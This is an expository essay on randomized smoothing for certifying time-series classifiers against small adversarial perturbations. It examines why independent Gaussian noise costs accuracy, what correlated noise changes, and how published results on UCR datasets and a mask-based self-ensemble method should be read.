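# Randomized smoothing on time series: why independent Gaussian noise costs accuracy, and what autocorrelated or structured noise changes

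## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Researchers developed it largely on images and later applied it to time series, which are measurements taken one after another, such as heart traces or machine vibrations. They kept the standard method, drawing noise separately at every time step as they had at every pixel. Most recorded signals change gradually from one step to the next, but independent noise does not. The effect of this mismatch depends on the role the noise plays in the guarantee.

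### Attacks, and defences with a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an input x so that the classifier gives x + δ a different, wrong label. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for time series and credits Fawaz and colleagues with first exposing classifiers' weakness to these perturbations on the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series datasets. The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the ℓ₂ norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of size 1 could move a single time step by 1, or each of 100 time steps by 0.1.

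Many defences are empirical. In adversarial training, for instance, developers search for damaging perturbations during training and train the model on them with the correct labels. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better one may succeed, and stronger attacks did later break many published heuristic defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Most such proofs analyse a neural network's internals and become unmanageable as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the network's outputs.

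The ordinary model that labels each noisy copy is the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under the noise:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise drawn independently at each time step, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes the intuition behind smoothing as averaging out perturbations that are dangerous but unlikely.

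The same construction works with averaged scores instead of votes. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), which deals with anomaly detection, starts from this average of scores under Gaussian noise.

### The Gaussian guarantee

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the top label under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same label for every perturbation smaller than

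R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f gives the top label to 90% of the noisy copies, the radius is about 0.64.

The two-label case shows why this holds. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the cloud by δ without changing its shape. When δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so a region that contains most of the first must also contain a good part of the second. The proof must establish how small that part can be when we know only p_A about f.

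Suppose, then, that an opponent could redraw the decision regions of f at will, provided that the top label keeps its share p_A of the original cloud. The opponent would give the top label those points where the original cloud is dense relative to the shifted one. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio of the densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies along the direction of δ. The worst possible region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing.) For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the shift, the top label's share is

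Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which falls to one half at the moment the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, and that happens when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example above, a perturbation of size 0.3 could cut the top label's share from 90% to about 75%, and no further.

Lecuyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues had earlier derived smaller radii for the same noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius R is the largest possible, because for any perturbation beyond R, some base classifier has exactly the observed probabilities but changes its smoothed label. A particular network's smoothed prediction may still hold beyond R. The radius is exact for a linear two-class classifier, but Cohen and colleagues also construct a base classifier whose smoothed prediction never changes, even though its certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of bound matters when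 comparing papers on time series, because Dong and colleagues use the older bound of Li and colleagues, which gives somewhat shorter radii from the same votes.

Independent noise spreads equally in all directions, so the guaranteed region is a ball. The guarantee therefore has the same ℓ₂ limit for a slow drift as for a jagged burst. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) attributes the search for other noise distributions to this restriction. Correlated noise, for example, produces an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

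### Estimating the vote

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. First they run noisy copies of the input through f and take the most frequent label as the candidate. Then they draw a fresh, larger batch and count how often f returns the candidate. Their experiments use 100 copies for the first step and 100,000 for the second. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate upward, because they chose the candidate for being the most frequent label in it. They use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for proportions. They assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with the lower bound in place of p_A. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

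The guarantee has a small failure rate α. With α set to 0.001, the chance that the procedure returns too large a radius for any given input is at most 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with one bit in every 64 inside a random number generator and distorted the apparent robustness by a factor of up to 81. The radius formula is specific to one noise distribution, so any change to that distribution requires a new proof.

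Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the data cannot show that p_A equals 1. They support only the bound α^(1/n), so the largest radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001 the formula gives these values:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
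| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give the same maximum radius of 3.8σ for the standard setting of 100,000 copies. Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and increases the maximum radius by about half. On 2019 hardware, certification with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for each larger ImageNet image.

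### The price of a larger noise level

More sampling therefore helps only so much, and a substantially larger radius needs a larger σ. Raising σ increases the radius directly as a multiplier, but it also reduces p_A when f can no longer recognise the noisy copies. On CIFAR-10 in 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured 83% accuracy for the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.12 and 47% at σ = 1.00. The lower noise levels could not certify large radii. At radius 1.0, no images were both correctly classified and certified with σ = 0.25, which can certify radii only up to about 0.95. The share was 22% for both σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00.

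Training methods have improved since then, but the trade-off remains. In a later comparison by Sun and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, plain training on noisy images gave 51.5% accuracy and certified 23.8% of images at radius 1.0. Their more specialised training certified 31.1% at the same radius but reduced accuracy to 42.0%.

The base classifier needs some training on noisy inputs. In a space with many dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies land near x, so clean training data contains nothing like them. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found smoothing ineffective without such training. They also proved that beyond a certain noise level, a model trained this way may be unable to fit every label in its training set. A better optimiser would not help, because the noisy versions of different classes overlap too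 much.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, it is the accuracy of g, with abstentions counted as errors. As r grows, certified accuracy declines gradually, then drops to zero at the largest radius that can be certified with the given σ and number of copies.

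Average certified radius summarises the curve in one number. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) computes it as the mean certified radius over the test set, counting wrong predictions as zero, which gives the area under the curve. Easy inputs can dominate this average because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. In their toy example, with two equally common classes and σ = 1, one classifier always returns the same label and another achieves p_A = 0.9 on every input. The second scores slightly higher with 100 noisy copies, 0.756 against 0.750, but with 200 copies the constant classifier scores higher, 0.913 against 0.909, although it is wrong on half the data. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or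 the whole distribution of p_A. The distribution is more useful for judging a choice of noise, since it shows how often f classifies the noisy copies correctly.

### Time series as inputs

A time series consists of T time steps, each with one number per channel. A single-lead heart trace has one channel, and a motion sensor that measures acceleration along three axes has three. The Gaussian certificate treats all these numbers as one long vector and ignores their order, so shuffling the time steps would not change the noise distribution or the radius formula.

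Practitioners often z-normalise each series before classification by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the result has mean 0 and variance 1. Both σ and the certified radius can then be compared with the size of the signal. Noise at σ = 1 has as much variance as the signal. A z-normalised series of 100 steps has an ℓ₂ norm of 10, so at σ = 0.5 the maximum radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9, is 19% of the signal's norm. The noise is much larger, with a typical norm of about 5. The radius applies to changes in the normalised series. Altering the raw recording also shifts its mean and standard deviation, so a guarantee in raw units has to account for those shifts.

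Autocorrelation and the power spectrum are two standard ways to describe the order in a series, which the certificate does not account for. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between values k steps apart. It is close to 1 when these values rise and fall together, and close to 0 when they have no linear relationship. The power spectrum describes the same structure by frequency. Any evenly sampled series is a sum of waves, from slow ones that complete a single cycle over the recording to fast ones that reverse at every step, and the spectrum gives each wave's contribution to the variance.

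Take a simplified signal from a belt around a person's chest, sampled ten times a second for ten seconds. Breathing produces a slow wave with two cycles, and the heartbeat adds a faint ripple with twelve. After z-normalisation, let breathing account for 95% of the variance and the heartbeat for 5%:

x_t = 1.378 sin(2π · 2t/100) + 0.316 sin(2π · 12t/100), for t = 1, …, 100.

If the recording repeated itself, its autocorrelation would be about 0.98 at a lag of one step and −0.90 at 25 steps, half a breath later. Its power spectrum has only two spikes, a tall one at two cycles for breathing and a short one at twelve for the heartbeat. Independent Gaussian noise has an expected autocorrelation of zero at every nonzero lag and a flat expected spectrum, so it is called white noise. Over the same 100 steps, about 2% of the noise's variance is at the breathing frequency, another 2% is at the heartbeat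 frequency, and nearly all the rest is at frequencies where the belt signal has no variance.

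## How independent Gaussian noise hides the information in a time series

The base classifier has to recognise each input through the noise, so the difficulty of its task depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. A z-normalised series has variance 1, so its average ratio per time step is 1/σ², which is 16 at σ = 0.25, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 1 at σ = 1. This average covers the whole signal, but a classifier may need only a small part of it. In the belt recording, breathing accounts for 95% of the variance, so a model that reads the heartbeat has to find the other 5% under the same noise.

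### Small, fast components vanish first

Independent noise raises a signal's expected power spectrum by the same amount at every frequency. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) derives this for diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. The Fourier transform splits a series into waves of different frequencies, and the transform of signal plus noise is the sum of their separate transforms. The power at each frequency is therefore the signal's power plus the noise's power plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the signal, so the noise adds only its own power, which is expected to be equal at all frequencies.

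Each frequency therefore has its own signal-to-noise ratio. In the belt recording at σ = 1, with 2% of the noise's variance at each wave's frequency, the ratio is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 for breathing and 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 for the heartbeat. The ratio falls to 1 at σ ≈ 1.6 for the heartbeat and at σ ≈ 6.9 for breathing.

*A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva et al., 2025) found this imbalance in images, video, audio and protein density maps, where slow components had variances orders of magnitude higher than fast ones. White noise therefore leaves the fast components with a lower signal-to-noise ratio at every noise level. In the paper's experiments, this affected what a network learned. A simple classifier given two summary statistics of the fast components could tell a standard diffusion model's images from real ones, but it did poorly when the model was trained with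 noise shaped to give every frequency the same ratio. Models trained with the reshaped noise did as well as those trained with white noise on standard image benchmarks, and better on datasets dominated by fast detail. These experiments tested generation, so they show only indirectly what a classifier would lose.

A flat noise floor also hides fast components in ordinary measurements. *High-frequency coronal Alfvénic waves observed with DKIST/Cryo-NIRSP* (2025) studied waves in the Sun's outer atmosphere and found that white measurement noise begins to dominate the spectrum at about 60 millihertz, or one oscillation every 17 seconds. The researchers could estimate the noise level and subtract it because signal power and noise power add. This recovers the average power of the fast waves but not the shape of any individual wave. A base classifier, however, has to label each noisy copy from its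 shape.

Independent Gaussian noise hides the smallest components of a signal first, whatever their frequency. In most recordings these are the fast components, but in a machine vibration with most of its variance at high frequencies, a faint slow drift would vanish first.

### Features built from differences suffer most

Many useful features of a time series are changes: slopes, sudden jumps, the steep edge of a heartbeat. Taking the difference between neighbouring steps removes most of a smooth signal, because neighbouring values are nearly equal. The noise values at the two steps are independent, so their variances add. If the signal has variance 1 and lag-one autocorrelation ρ, the signal-to-noise ratio of the one-step change is

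2(1 − ρ) / 2σ² = (1 − ρ)/σ².

With ρ = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the signal's one-step change has a variance of 0.02 and the noise's has a variance of 0.125. The signal-to-noise variance ratio is therefore 0.16 for one-step changes, compared with 16 for the level of the signal. Raising the ratio for one-step changes to 1 would require reducing σ to 0.1, which would also reduce the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 noisy copies from 0.95 to 0.38.

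In the belt recording, the heartbeat contributes only 5% of the variance in level but about 64% of the variance in one-step changes, because it moves faster than breathing. A model might therefore rely on one-step changes to detect the heartbeat, which is a good approach on clean recordings. At σ = 0.25, however, the overall signal-to-noise ratio of these changes is about 0.34, so most of their variance is noise.

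Noise obscures changes over longer intervals much less. Belt readings 25 steps (half a breath) apart have an autocorrelation of −0.90, so their difference has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.90/σ², or about 30 at σ = 0.25. This is higher than the ratio for a single reading.

Adding 25 successive one-step changes gives exactly the 25-step change. Each noise value between the endpoints enters two successive differences with opposite signs, so it cancels in the sum. A network that computes one-step changes in its first layer can therefore recover slow movements in later layers if it learns to add those changes. The noise does not cancel in rules that treat each small change separately, such as counting peaks or measuring roughness.

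### What training on noisy copies repairs

A classifier can separate smooth from rough series by their mean squared one-step change. If the smooth series have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99 and the rough series 0.96, their mean squared changes are about 0.02 and 0.08, and a threshold of 0.04 separates them on clean data. Independent noise at σ = 0.25 adds 0.125 to both, giving 0.145 and 0.205. Both values are well above the threshold, so the classifier labels almost every noisy copy of either kind "rough".

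The resulting vote is nearly unanimous, and the certificate reflects only that agreement. With 100,000 copies, a smooth series can receive the wrong label with a certified radius close to the maximum of 0.95. A large radius is therefore no evidence that the base classifier can still recognise its inputs.

Training on noisy copies can move the threshold to about 0.175. For series of 100 steps, the measured roughness varies between copies by roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so this threshold labels about nine copies in ten correctly. At σ = 1, the expected roughness values are 2.02 and 2.08, but the variation between copies is about 0.35, so even the best threshold is right only about 53% of the time. Training could still help if the network learned to use a different feature, such as changes between averages of several steps.

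Experiments on images support matching the training noise to the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues held the smoothing noise at σ = 0.5 and trained base classifiers at several noise levels. Certified accuracy was lower when the two levels differed, and training with too little noise appeared worse than training with too much. Gao and colleagues found on four image datasets that accuracy fell steeply at a lower σ for models trained without noise than for models trained with it. Dong and colleagues also train their time-series classifiers with independent Gaussian noise.

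Gao and colleagues illustrate the limit of noise training with nine points on a plane, eight labelled +1 and one labelled −1. With a little noise, a noise-trained rule can label all nine correctly. With more noise, it mislabels the −1 point because noisy copies of the neighbouring points outnumber that point's own copies around its location.

They also gave handwritten digits random labels, so that similar images often had different labels, and repeated the training 30 times. Without noise, the network fitted every training label, but its training accuracy fell steadily as they increased the noise. Random labels are an extreme case, but a time-series task has the same difficulty wherever a small detail distinguishes two similar recordings.

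### The accuracy limit for two known signals

A simple case shows how much of this difficulty remains even with the best training. Suppose an input is equally likely to be either of two known signals, a or b, and the base classifier must identify it from a single noisy copy y. Let s = a − b, and let the noise be N(0, Σ), where the covariance matrix Σ gives the noise's variance at each step and its covariance between steps.

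The best rule is to choose the signal that makes y more probable. For Gaussian noise, this means computing the score

sᵀΣ⁻¹( y − (a + b)/2 )

and choosing a if the score is positive. When the true signal is a, the score has mean ½sᵀΣ⁻¹s and variance sᵀΣ⁻¹s. When it is b, the mean has the opposite sign and the variance is the same. Dividing the distance from zero by the standard deviation gives the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve on noisy copies:

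Φ( ½√(sᵀΣ⁻¹s) ).

For independent noise, Σ = σ²I and the limit becomes Φ(‖s‖/2σ). The decision boundary lies halfway between the signals, at distance ‖s‖/2 from each.

Consider the belt recording with and without its heartbeat, leaving the breathing wave unchanged. The heartbeat has variance 0.05 over 100 steps, so ‖s‖ = √5 ≈ 2.24. Removing the breathing wave instead would give ‖s‖ = √95 ≈ 9.75. The limits on the share of noisy copies labelled correctly are:

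| Noise level σ | Heartbeat present or absent | Breathing present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 88.8% |

A larger network or more training data cannot improve on these figures, because the rule is already given both signals exactly. In a real task, the classifier must also handle variation within each class.

The limit applies to each noisy copy, but the smoothed classifier takes a vote over many. With only these two signals, more than half the copies receive the right label at every σ, so the smoothed prediction stays correct. Its exact certified radius is also the same at every σ, because substituting Φ(‖s‖/2σ) for p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives ‖s‖/2, or 1.12 for the heartbeat. The choice of σ matters when the vote is estimated from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius when σ is small and may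 be too few to establish a majority when σ is very large.

Adding one more signal can make the majority vote wrong. Suppose a heartbeat of the usual size is "normal", while a missing heartbeat and one twice the usual size are both "abnormal". The three signals are equally common, and the normal one lies midway between the other two. The base classifier that labels the most noisy copies correctly begins to label most copies of the normal signal "abnormal" at σ ≈ 1.5, and above σ ≈ 1.9 it labels every copy of all three signals "abnormal". A wider "normal" region could keep all three votes correct by small margins, but it would mislabel more individual copies, and ordinary noise training penalises those errors.

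### Averaging preserves slow and wide differences

A classifier can reduce independent noise by averaging neighbouring time steps. The mean of k independent noise values has variance σ²/k, while a signal that barely changes over those k steps keeps nearly all its variance. Averaging ten steps of the belt recording reduces the noise variance to a tenth and preserves about 88% of the breathing variance, so the signal-to-noise ratio for breathing rises almost ninefold.

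The same average leaves only about 2.5% of the variance of the heartbeat, which completes a cycle in just over eight steps. Averaging four steps instead preserves 46% of the variance and improves the heartbeat's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.8. A plain average of a given length suits a particular range of frequencies, and a network has to learn which range contains the class difference.

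A network can also combine evidence from a fast pattern if the pattern lasts long enough. The best two-signal rule multiplies the value at each time step by the expected difference and adds the results, so the peaks and troughs of a known wave reinforce each other. This is why 86.8% accuracy is possible for the heartbeat at σ = 1, although its average ratio at a single time step is only 0.05.

Width matters in the same way for a non-repeating feature. If two signals differ by 0.5 over k consecutive steps, then ‖s‖ = 0.5√k. At σ = 1, the best possible accuracy on noisy copies rises quickly with k:

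| Steps over which the signals differ | Best accuracy on noisy copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% |
| 4 | 69.1% |
| 16 | 84.1% |
| 64 | 97.7% |

A difference half as large as the noise's standard deviation is very hard to detect if it lasts one time step, but easy to detect if it lasts 64. Independent noise can therefore be a reasonable choice for slowly changing signals whose classes differ over many steps, even if the noisy copies look jagged.

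Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for images. They turn a smoothed classifier for small images into one for images with twice as many pixels in each direction by averaging every two-by-two block. The new classifier makes the same predictions at twice the noise level and has twice the certified radius. In their example, a hummingbird under noise at σ = 0.5 is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56.

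Averaging each group of k steps lets a classifier tolerate √k times as much noise and certify √k times the radius. If a sensor records four times as fast, the classifier can therefore tolerate twice the σ, as long as the class is visible in the four-step averages. If the class is visible only in the finer recording, averaging removes the detail needed to identify it.

### What changes with the length of the series

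The larger radius from faster sampling does not allow a larger change at every step. A perturbation of size R, spread evenly over T steps, changes each step by R/√T. With four times as many steps and twice the radius, the change per step stays the same.

At a fixed σ, the guarantee against evenly spread perturbations weakens as the series gets longer. At σ = 0.5, the maximum radius is about 1.9 at any length. This allows an evenly spread change of 0.19 per step over 100 steps, but only 0.019 per step over 10,000. The typical norm of the noise, σ√T, grows from 5 to 50 over the same range. At both lengths, the guarantee still covers a change of just under 1.9 confined to a single step.

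Whether a larger σ can make up for the extra length depends on how the class difference grows. If the heartbeat continues through a recording four times as long, ‖s‖ doubles, and σ can double without lowering the two-signal accuracy limit. The certified radius can then double too, so the permitted change per step stays the same. If the difference is a single event of fixed size, ‖s‖ doesn't grow as the recording gets longer, and raising σ to protect the longer series makes the event harder to recognise.

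In a longer recording, noise is also more likely to produce something that looks like a short event. The two-signal limit assumes that the classifier knows where to look. When it must search for a one-step spike, the largest of 100 independent noise values averages about 2.5σ, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9σ. A spike of height 3σ would usually exceed the highest noise peak in a recording of 100 steps, but usually not in one of 10,000.

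### Jitter and blur in forecasting

Outside certified robustness, Koohfar (2025) also questions the use of independent noise on time series. *Structured Noise Modeling for Enhanced Time-Series Forecasting* calls the effect of this noise "jitter" and argues that a denoising network trained on it learns the wrong task. Forecasts are usually smooth curves with errors in their finer shape, so a network trained to remove jitter may learn little about correcting those errors.

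Koohfar's method produces a forecast, adds correlated noise to it, and then uses a second network to restore the detail. The noise comes from a Gaussian process, a model of random curves in which nearby values are correlated. The noise is learned together with both networks and is still added when making predictions. Koohfar tested two forecasting networks, Autoformer and Informer, on electricity use, road traffic and solar power, at four forecast lengths each.

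The correlated-noise version had a lower mean squared error than the independent-noise version in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Informer's 48-step traffic forecast, where the error was 0.395 with independent noise and 0.399 with correlated noise. The largest gap was in Autoformer's 96-step electricity forecast, where the error was 0.211 with correlated noise, 0.316 with independent noise and 0.230 for the original network without noise. However, independent noise matched or improved on the original Informer in all 12 comparisons.

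These results concern forecasting accuracy, and the paper includes no robustness certificate. Koohfar adds the noise to a forecast instead of an input and limits the independent noise to a learned σ of at most 0.1. The correlated noise also has a learned shape, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation at equal variance.

The argument against jitter may even favour independent noise in randomized smoothing. Noise that a network can easily separate from the signal is poor training for a denoiser, but it helps a base classifier that must label noisy copies correctly. The two-signal limit shows the trade-off between independent noise and correlated noise, here with σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.9ᵏ between values k steps apart. When two signals differ by 0.5 at a single step in the middle of a long series, the best possible accuracy is 60% under independent noise and 78% under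 correlated noise. When they differ by 0.5 over 64 steps, it is 98% under independent noise and 81% under correlated noise.

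## Measured accuracy under independent Gaussian noise

The best possible accuracy on noisy copies depends on how far apart the classes are relative to σ. Independent noise should therefore severely reduce accuracy on some time-series tasks and barely affect it on others, and Dong and colleagues found both outcomes in one experiment. They concluded that smoothing performs only modestly on time series, but this conclusion averages over large differences between datasets.

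### Accuracy on six datasets

The experiment used six single-channel datasets from the UCR archive. ChlorineConcentration contains sensor readings of 166 steps in three classes. CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ contain motion recordings of 300 steps in 12 classes. CBF and SyntheticControl contain artificial series, with 128 steps and three classes in CBF and 60 steps and six classes in SyntheticControl.

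On each dataset, Dong and colleagues trained a convolutional network (InceptionTime), a network with recurrent layers (LSTM-FCN) and a network with attention (MACNN). They used the same σ in training and certification, doubling it from 0.1 up to 1.6. Each vote used 1,000 noisy copies, with a failure rate of 0.001. The smoothed InceptionTime classifier had these accuracies:

| Dataset | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.6 |
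|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 82.1% | 74.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% | 54.8% |
| CricketX | 82.3% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.3% | 78.5% |
| CricketY | 82.6% | 83.1% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| CricketZ | 83.1% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| CBF | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| SyntheticControl | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

ChlorineConcentration and CricketX start at almost the same accuracy. By σ = 1.6, accuracy has fallen by 27 points on ChlorineConcentration (about 1,050 of 3,840 test series), about 4 points on CricketX (about 15 of 390) and 1 point on SyntheticControl (3 of 300). For a z-normalised series, noise at σ = 1.6 has more than 2.5 times the variance of the signal, so on five of the six datasets, classifiers lose little accuracy even when their inputs are mostly noise.

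The other two networks also lost accuracy on ChlorineConcentration, with MACNN falling from 80.0% to 54.7% and LSTM-FCN from 69.3% to 54.3%. The choice of network made more difference on CricketX, where MACNN dropped to 69.7% at σ = 1.6 while InceptionTime still reached 78.5%. With only 390 test series, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The comparison also starts at σ = 0.1, so it leaves out the accuracy lost between no noise and that level.

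### A possible explanation for the difference

Training set size, number of classes and series length do not explain the result. ChlorineConcentration has 467 training series, more than any of the others, while CBF has 30. ChlorineConcentration has the same number of classes as CBF, and its series length is between those of CBF and CricketX.

The size of the differences between classes is a more likely explanation, though Dong and colleagues did not test it. The CBF classes are a plateau, a rising ramp and a falling ramp, each lasting dozens of steps. SyntheticControl consists of trends, cycles and lasting shifts in level. A network can recognise such shapes by averaging over many steps. Both datasets also contain random noise at every step by design, so a classifier must learn to ignore noise even without smoothing. The Cricket recordings are of hand gestures, which probably also differ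 in broad movements.

The two-signal limit predicts a fall like this if the classes in ChlorineConcentration differ only slightly. For two known signals separated by a distance ‖s‖ of 0.5, accuracy on noisy copies is at most 99% at σ = 0.1, 73% at σ = 0.4 and 56% at σ = 1.6. At a distance of 5, the limit is still 94% at σ = 1.6. Measuring the distances between similar series from different classes would test this explanation. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell whether the missing detail varies quickly or slowly.

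### Larger radii from a failing classifier

Judged by average certified radius at σ = 1.6, ChlorineConcentration is the most robust of the six datasets, although Dong and colleagues describe it as the most susceptible to attack. For InceptionTime, the average radius on ChlorineConcentration rises from 0.144 at σ = 0.1 to 0.243 at σ = 0.4 and 3.228 at σ = 1.6, where accuracy is only 54.8%. The next highest average at σ = 1.6 is 2.078, on CricketX.

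Part of the reason is that the published average seems to include the radii of wrong predictions, which researchers usually count as zero. On CBF at σ = 0.1, where nearly every prediction is correct, the average is 0.248, or 2.48σ, which must be close to the maximum for the experiment's 1,000 copies. At σ = 1.6 the same maximum would be about 3.97. Only 54.8% of predictions are correct there, so an average that counted the wrong ones as zero could not exceed 2.2. Under this usual definition, the average would be between 1.4 and 2.2.

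Even the maximum radius of 2.48σ seems too high. When all 1,000 copies get the same prediction, the Clopper–Pearson bound on p_A gives a radius of 2.46σ with the exact formula of Cohen and colleagues, and only about 2.0σ with the older bound that Dong and colleagues use. Dong and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by a different method, so their radii are more useful for comparing models than as strict guarantees.

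Dividing the average radius by σ removes the direct effect of the noise level and leaves a measure of how one-sided the votes are:

| Dataset | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| CricketX | 2.30 | 2.18 | 2.04 | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| CBF | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 1.97 | 1.28 |
| SyntheticControl | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

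On three of these datasets, the votes become closer as the noise increases, as expected when classification becomes harder. On ChlorineConcentration, they become closer up to σ = 0.4 and then more one-sided again. Since more noise cannot make the classes easier to distinguish, the model has probably begun to return the same label for almost every input.

The three networks have nearly identical accuracies at σ = 1.6, all between 54.3% and 54.8%. This fits the explanation, because a classifier that always returns the most common label is right exactly as often as that label occurs. Dong and colleagues give the number of classes in each dataset but not how common each class is. Counting the labels in the public test set, and how often each model returns each label, would show whether the explanation is correct.

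A slight imbalance between classes is enough to cause such a collapse. Suppose the training data contains two known signals, one making up 54% of the examples and the other 46%. The rule that labels the most noisy copies correctly favours the more common signal when the evidence is weak. It mislabels most copies of the rarer signal once

σ > ‖s‖ / √(2 ln(0.54/0.46)) ≈ 1.8‖s‖.

For ‖s‖ = 0.5, this happens at σ ≈ 0.9. Beyond that point, more noise shifts both votes further toward the common label. The certified radius therefore grows for both signals, even though the smoothed classifier misclassifies one of them.

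### One network voting over masks

Dong and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the independent noise but makes the base classifier's output less variable. During training, they add noise to each series and then set about 10% of its time steps to zero, choosing different steps each time. One version masks scattered steps and the other masks whole segments. For certification, they fix five masks, apply all five to every noisy copy, average the network's outputs and count the winning label as one vote. The masks must stay fixed because the certificate requires the base classifier to always give the same input the same label.

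This "self-ensemble" imitates a deep ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks. Compared with training one InceptionTime network on ChlorineConcentration, training a deep ensemble took nearly five times as long, while training with masks took about the same time. Both methods need five network evaluations for every noisy copy during certification.

The supporting argument concerns the margin, which is the score of one label minus the score of a rival. If the margin varies between noisy copies as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the first label beats the rival with probability Φ(μ/τ). Averaging m outputs with correlation ζ between them multiplies the variance by

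(1 + ζ(m − 1)) / m.

With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its original value. A label that beat its rival on 84% of noisy copies would then beat it on 90%, which increases the certified radius.

However, the same calculation applies when the correct label is not the most common prediction. If the model predicted the correct label on only 16% of copies before, it does so on 10% afterwards, and the wrong prediction gains a larger radius. The argument also assumes that masking leaves the average output unchanged, which the measured accuracies often contradict.

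The results for InceptionTime include both large gains in radius and large losses in accuracy:

| Dataset and noise level | Measure | Single network | Deep ensemble | Scattered masks | Segment masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, σ = 0.2 | Accuracy | 74.6% | 75.4% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| | Average radius | 0.188 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| ChlorineConcentration, σ = 0.4 | Accuracy | 59.5% | 61.7% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
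| | Average radius | 0.243 | 0.361 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| SyntheticControl, σ = 1.6 | Accuracy | 98.7% | 98.3% | 45.0% | 65.7% |
| | Average radius | 1.182 | 1.196 | 1.469 | 1.315 |

At σ = 0.4 on ChlorineConcentration, masking more than doubles the average radius with almost no loss of accuracy. On SyntheticControl at σ = 1.6, scattered masks increase the average radius by about a quarter but cut accuracy by more than half, so the method with the largest average radius in that row is also the least accurate.

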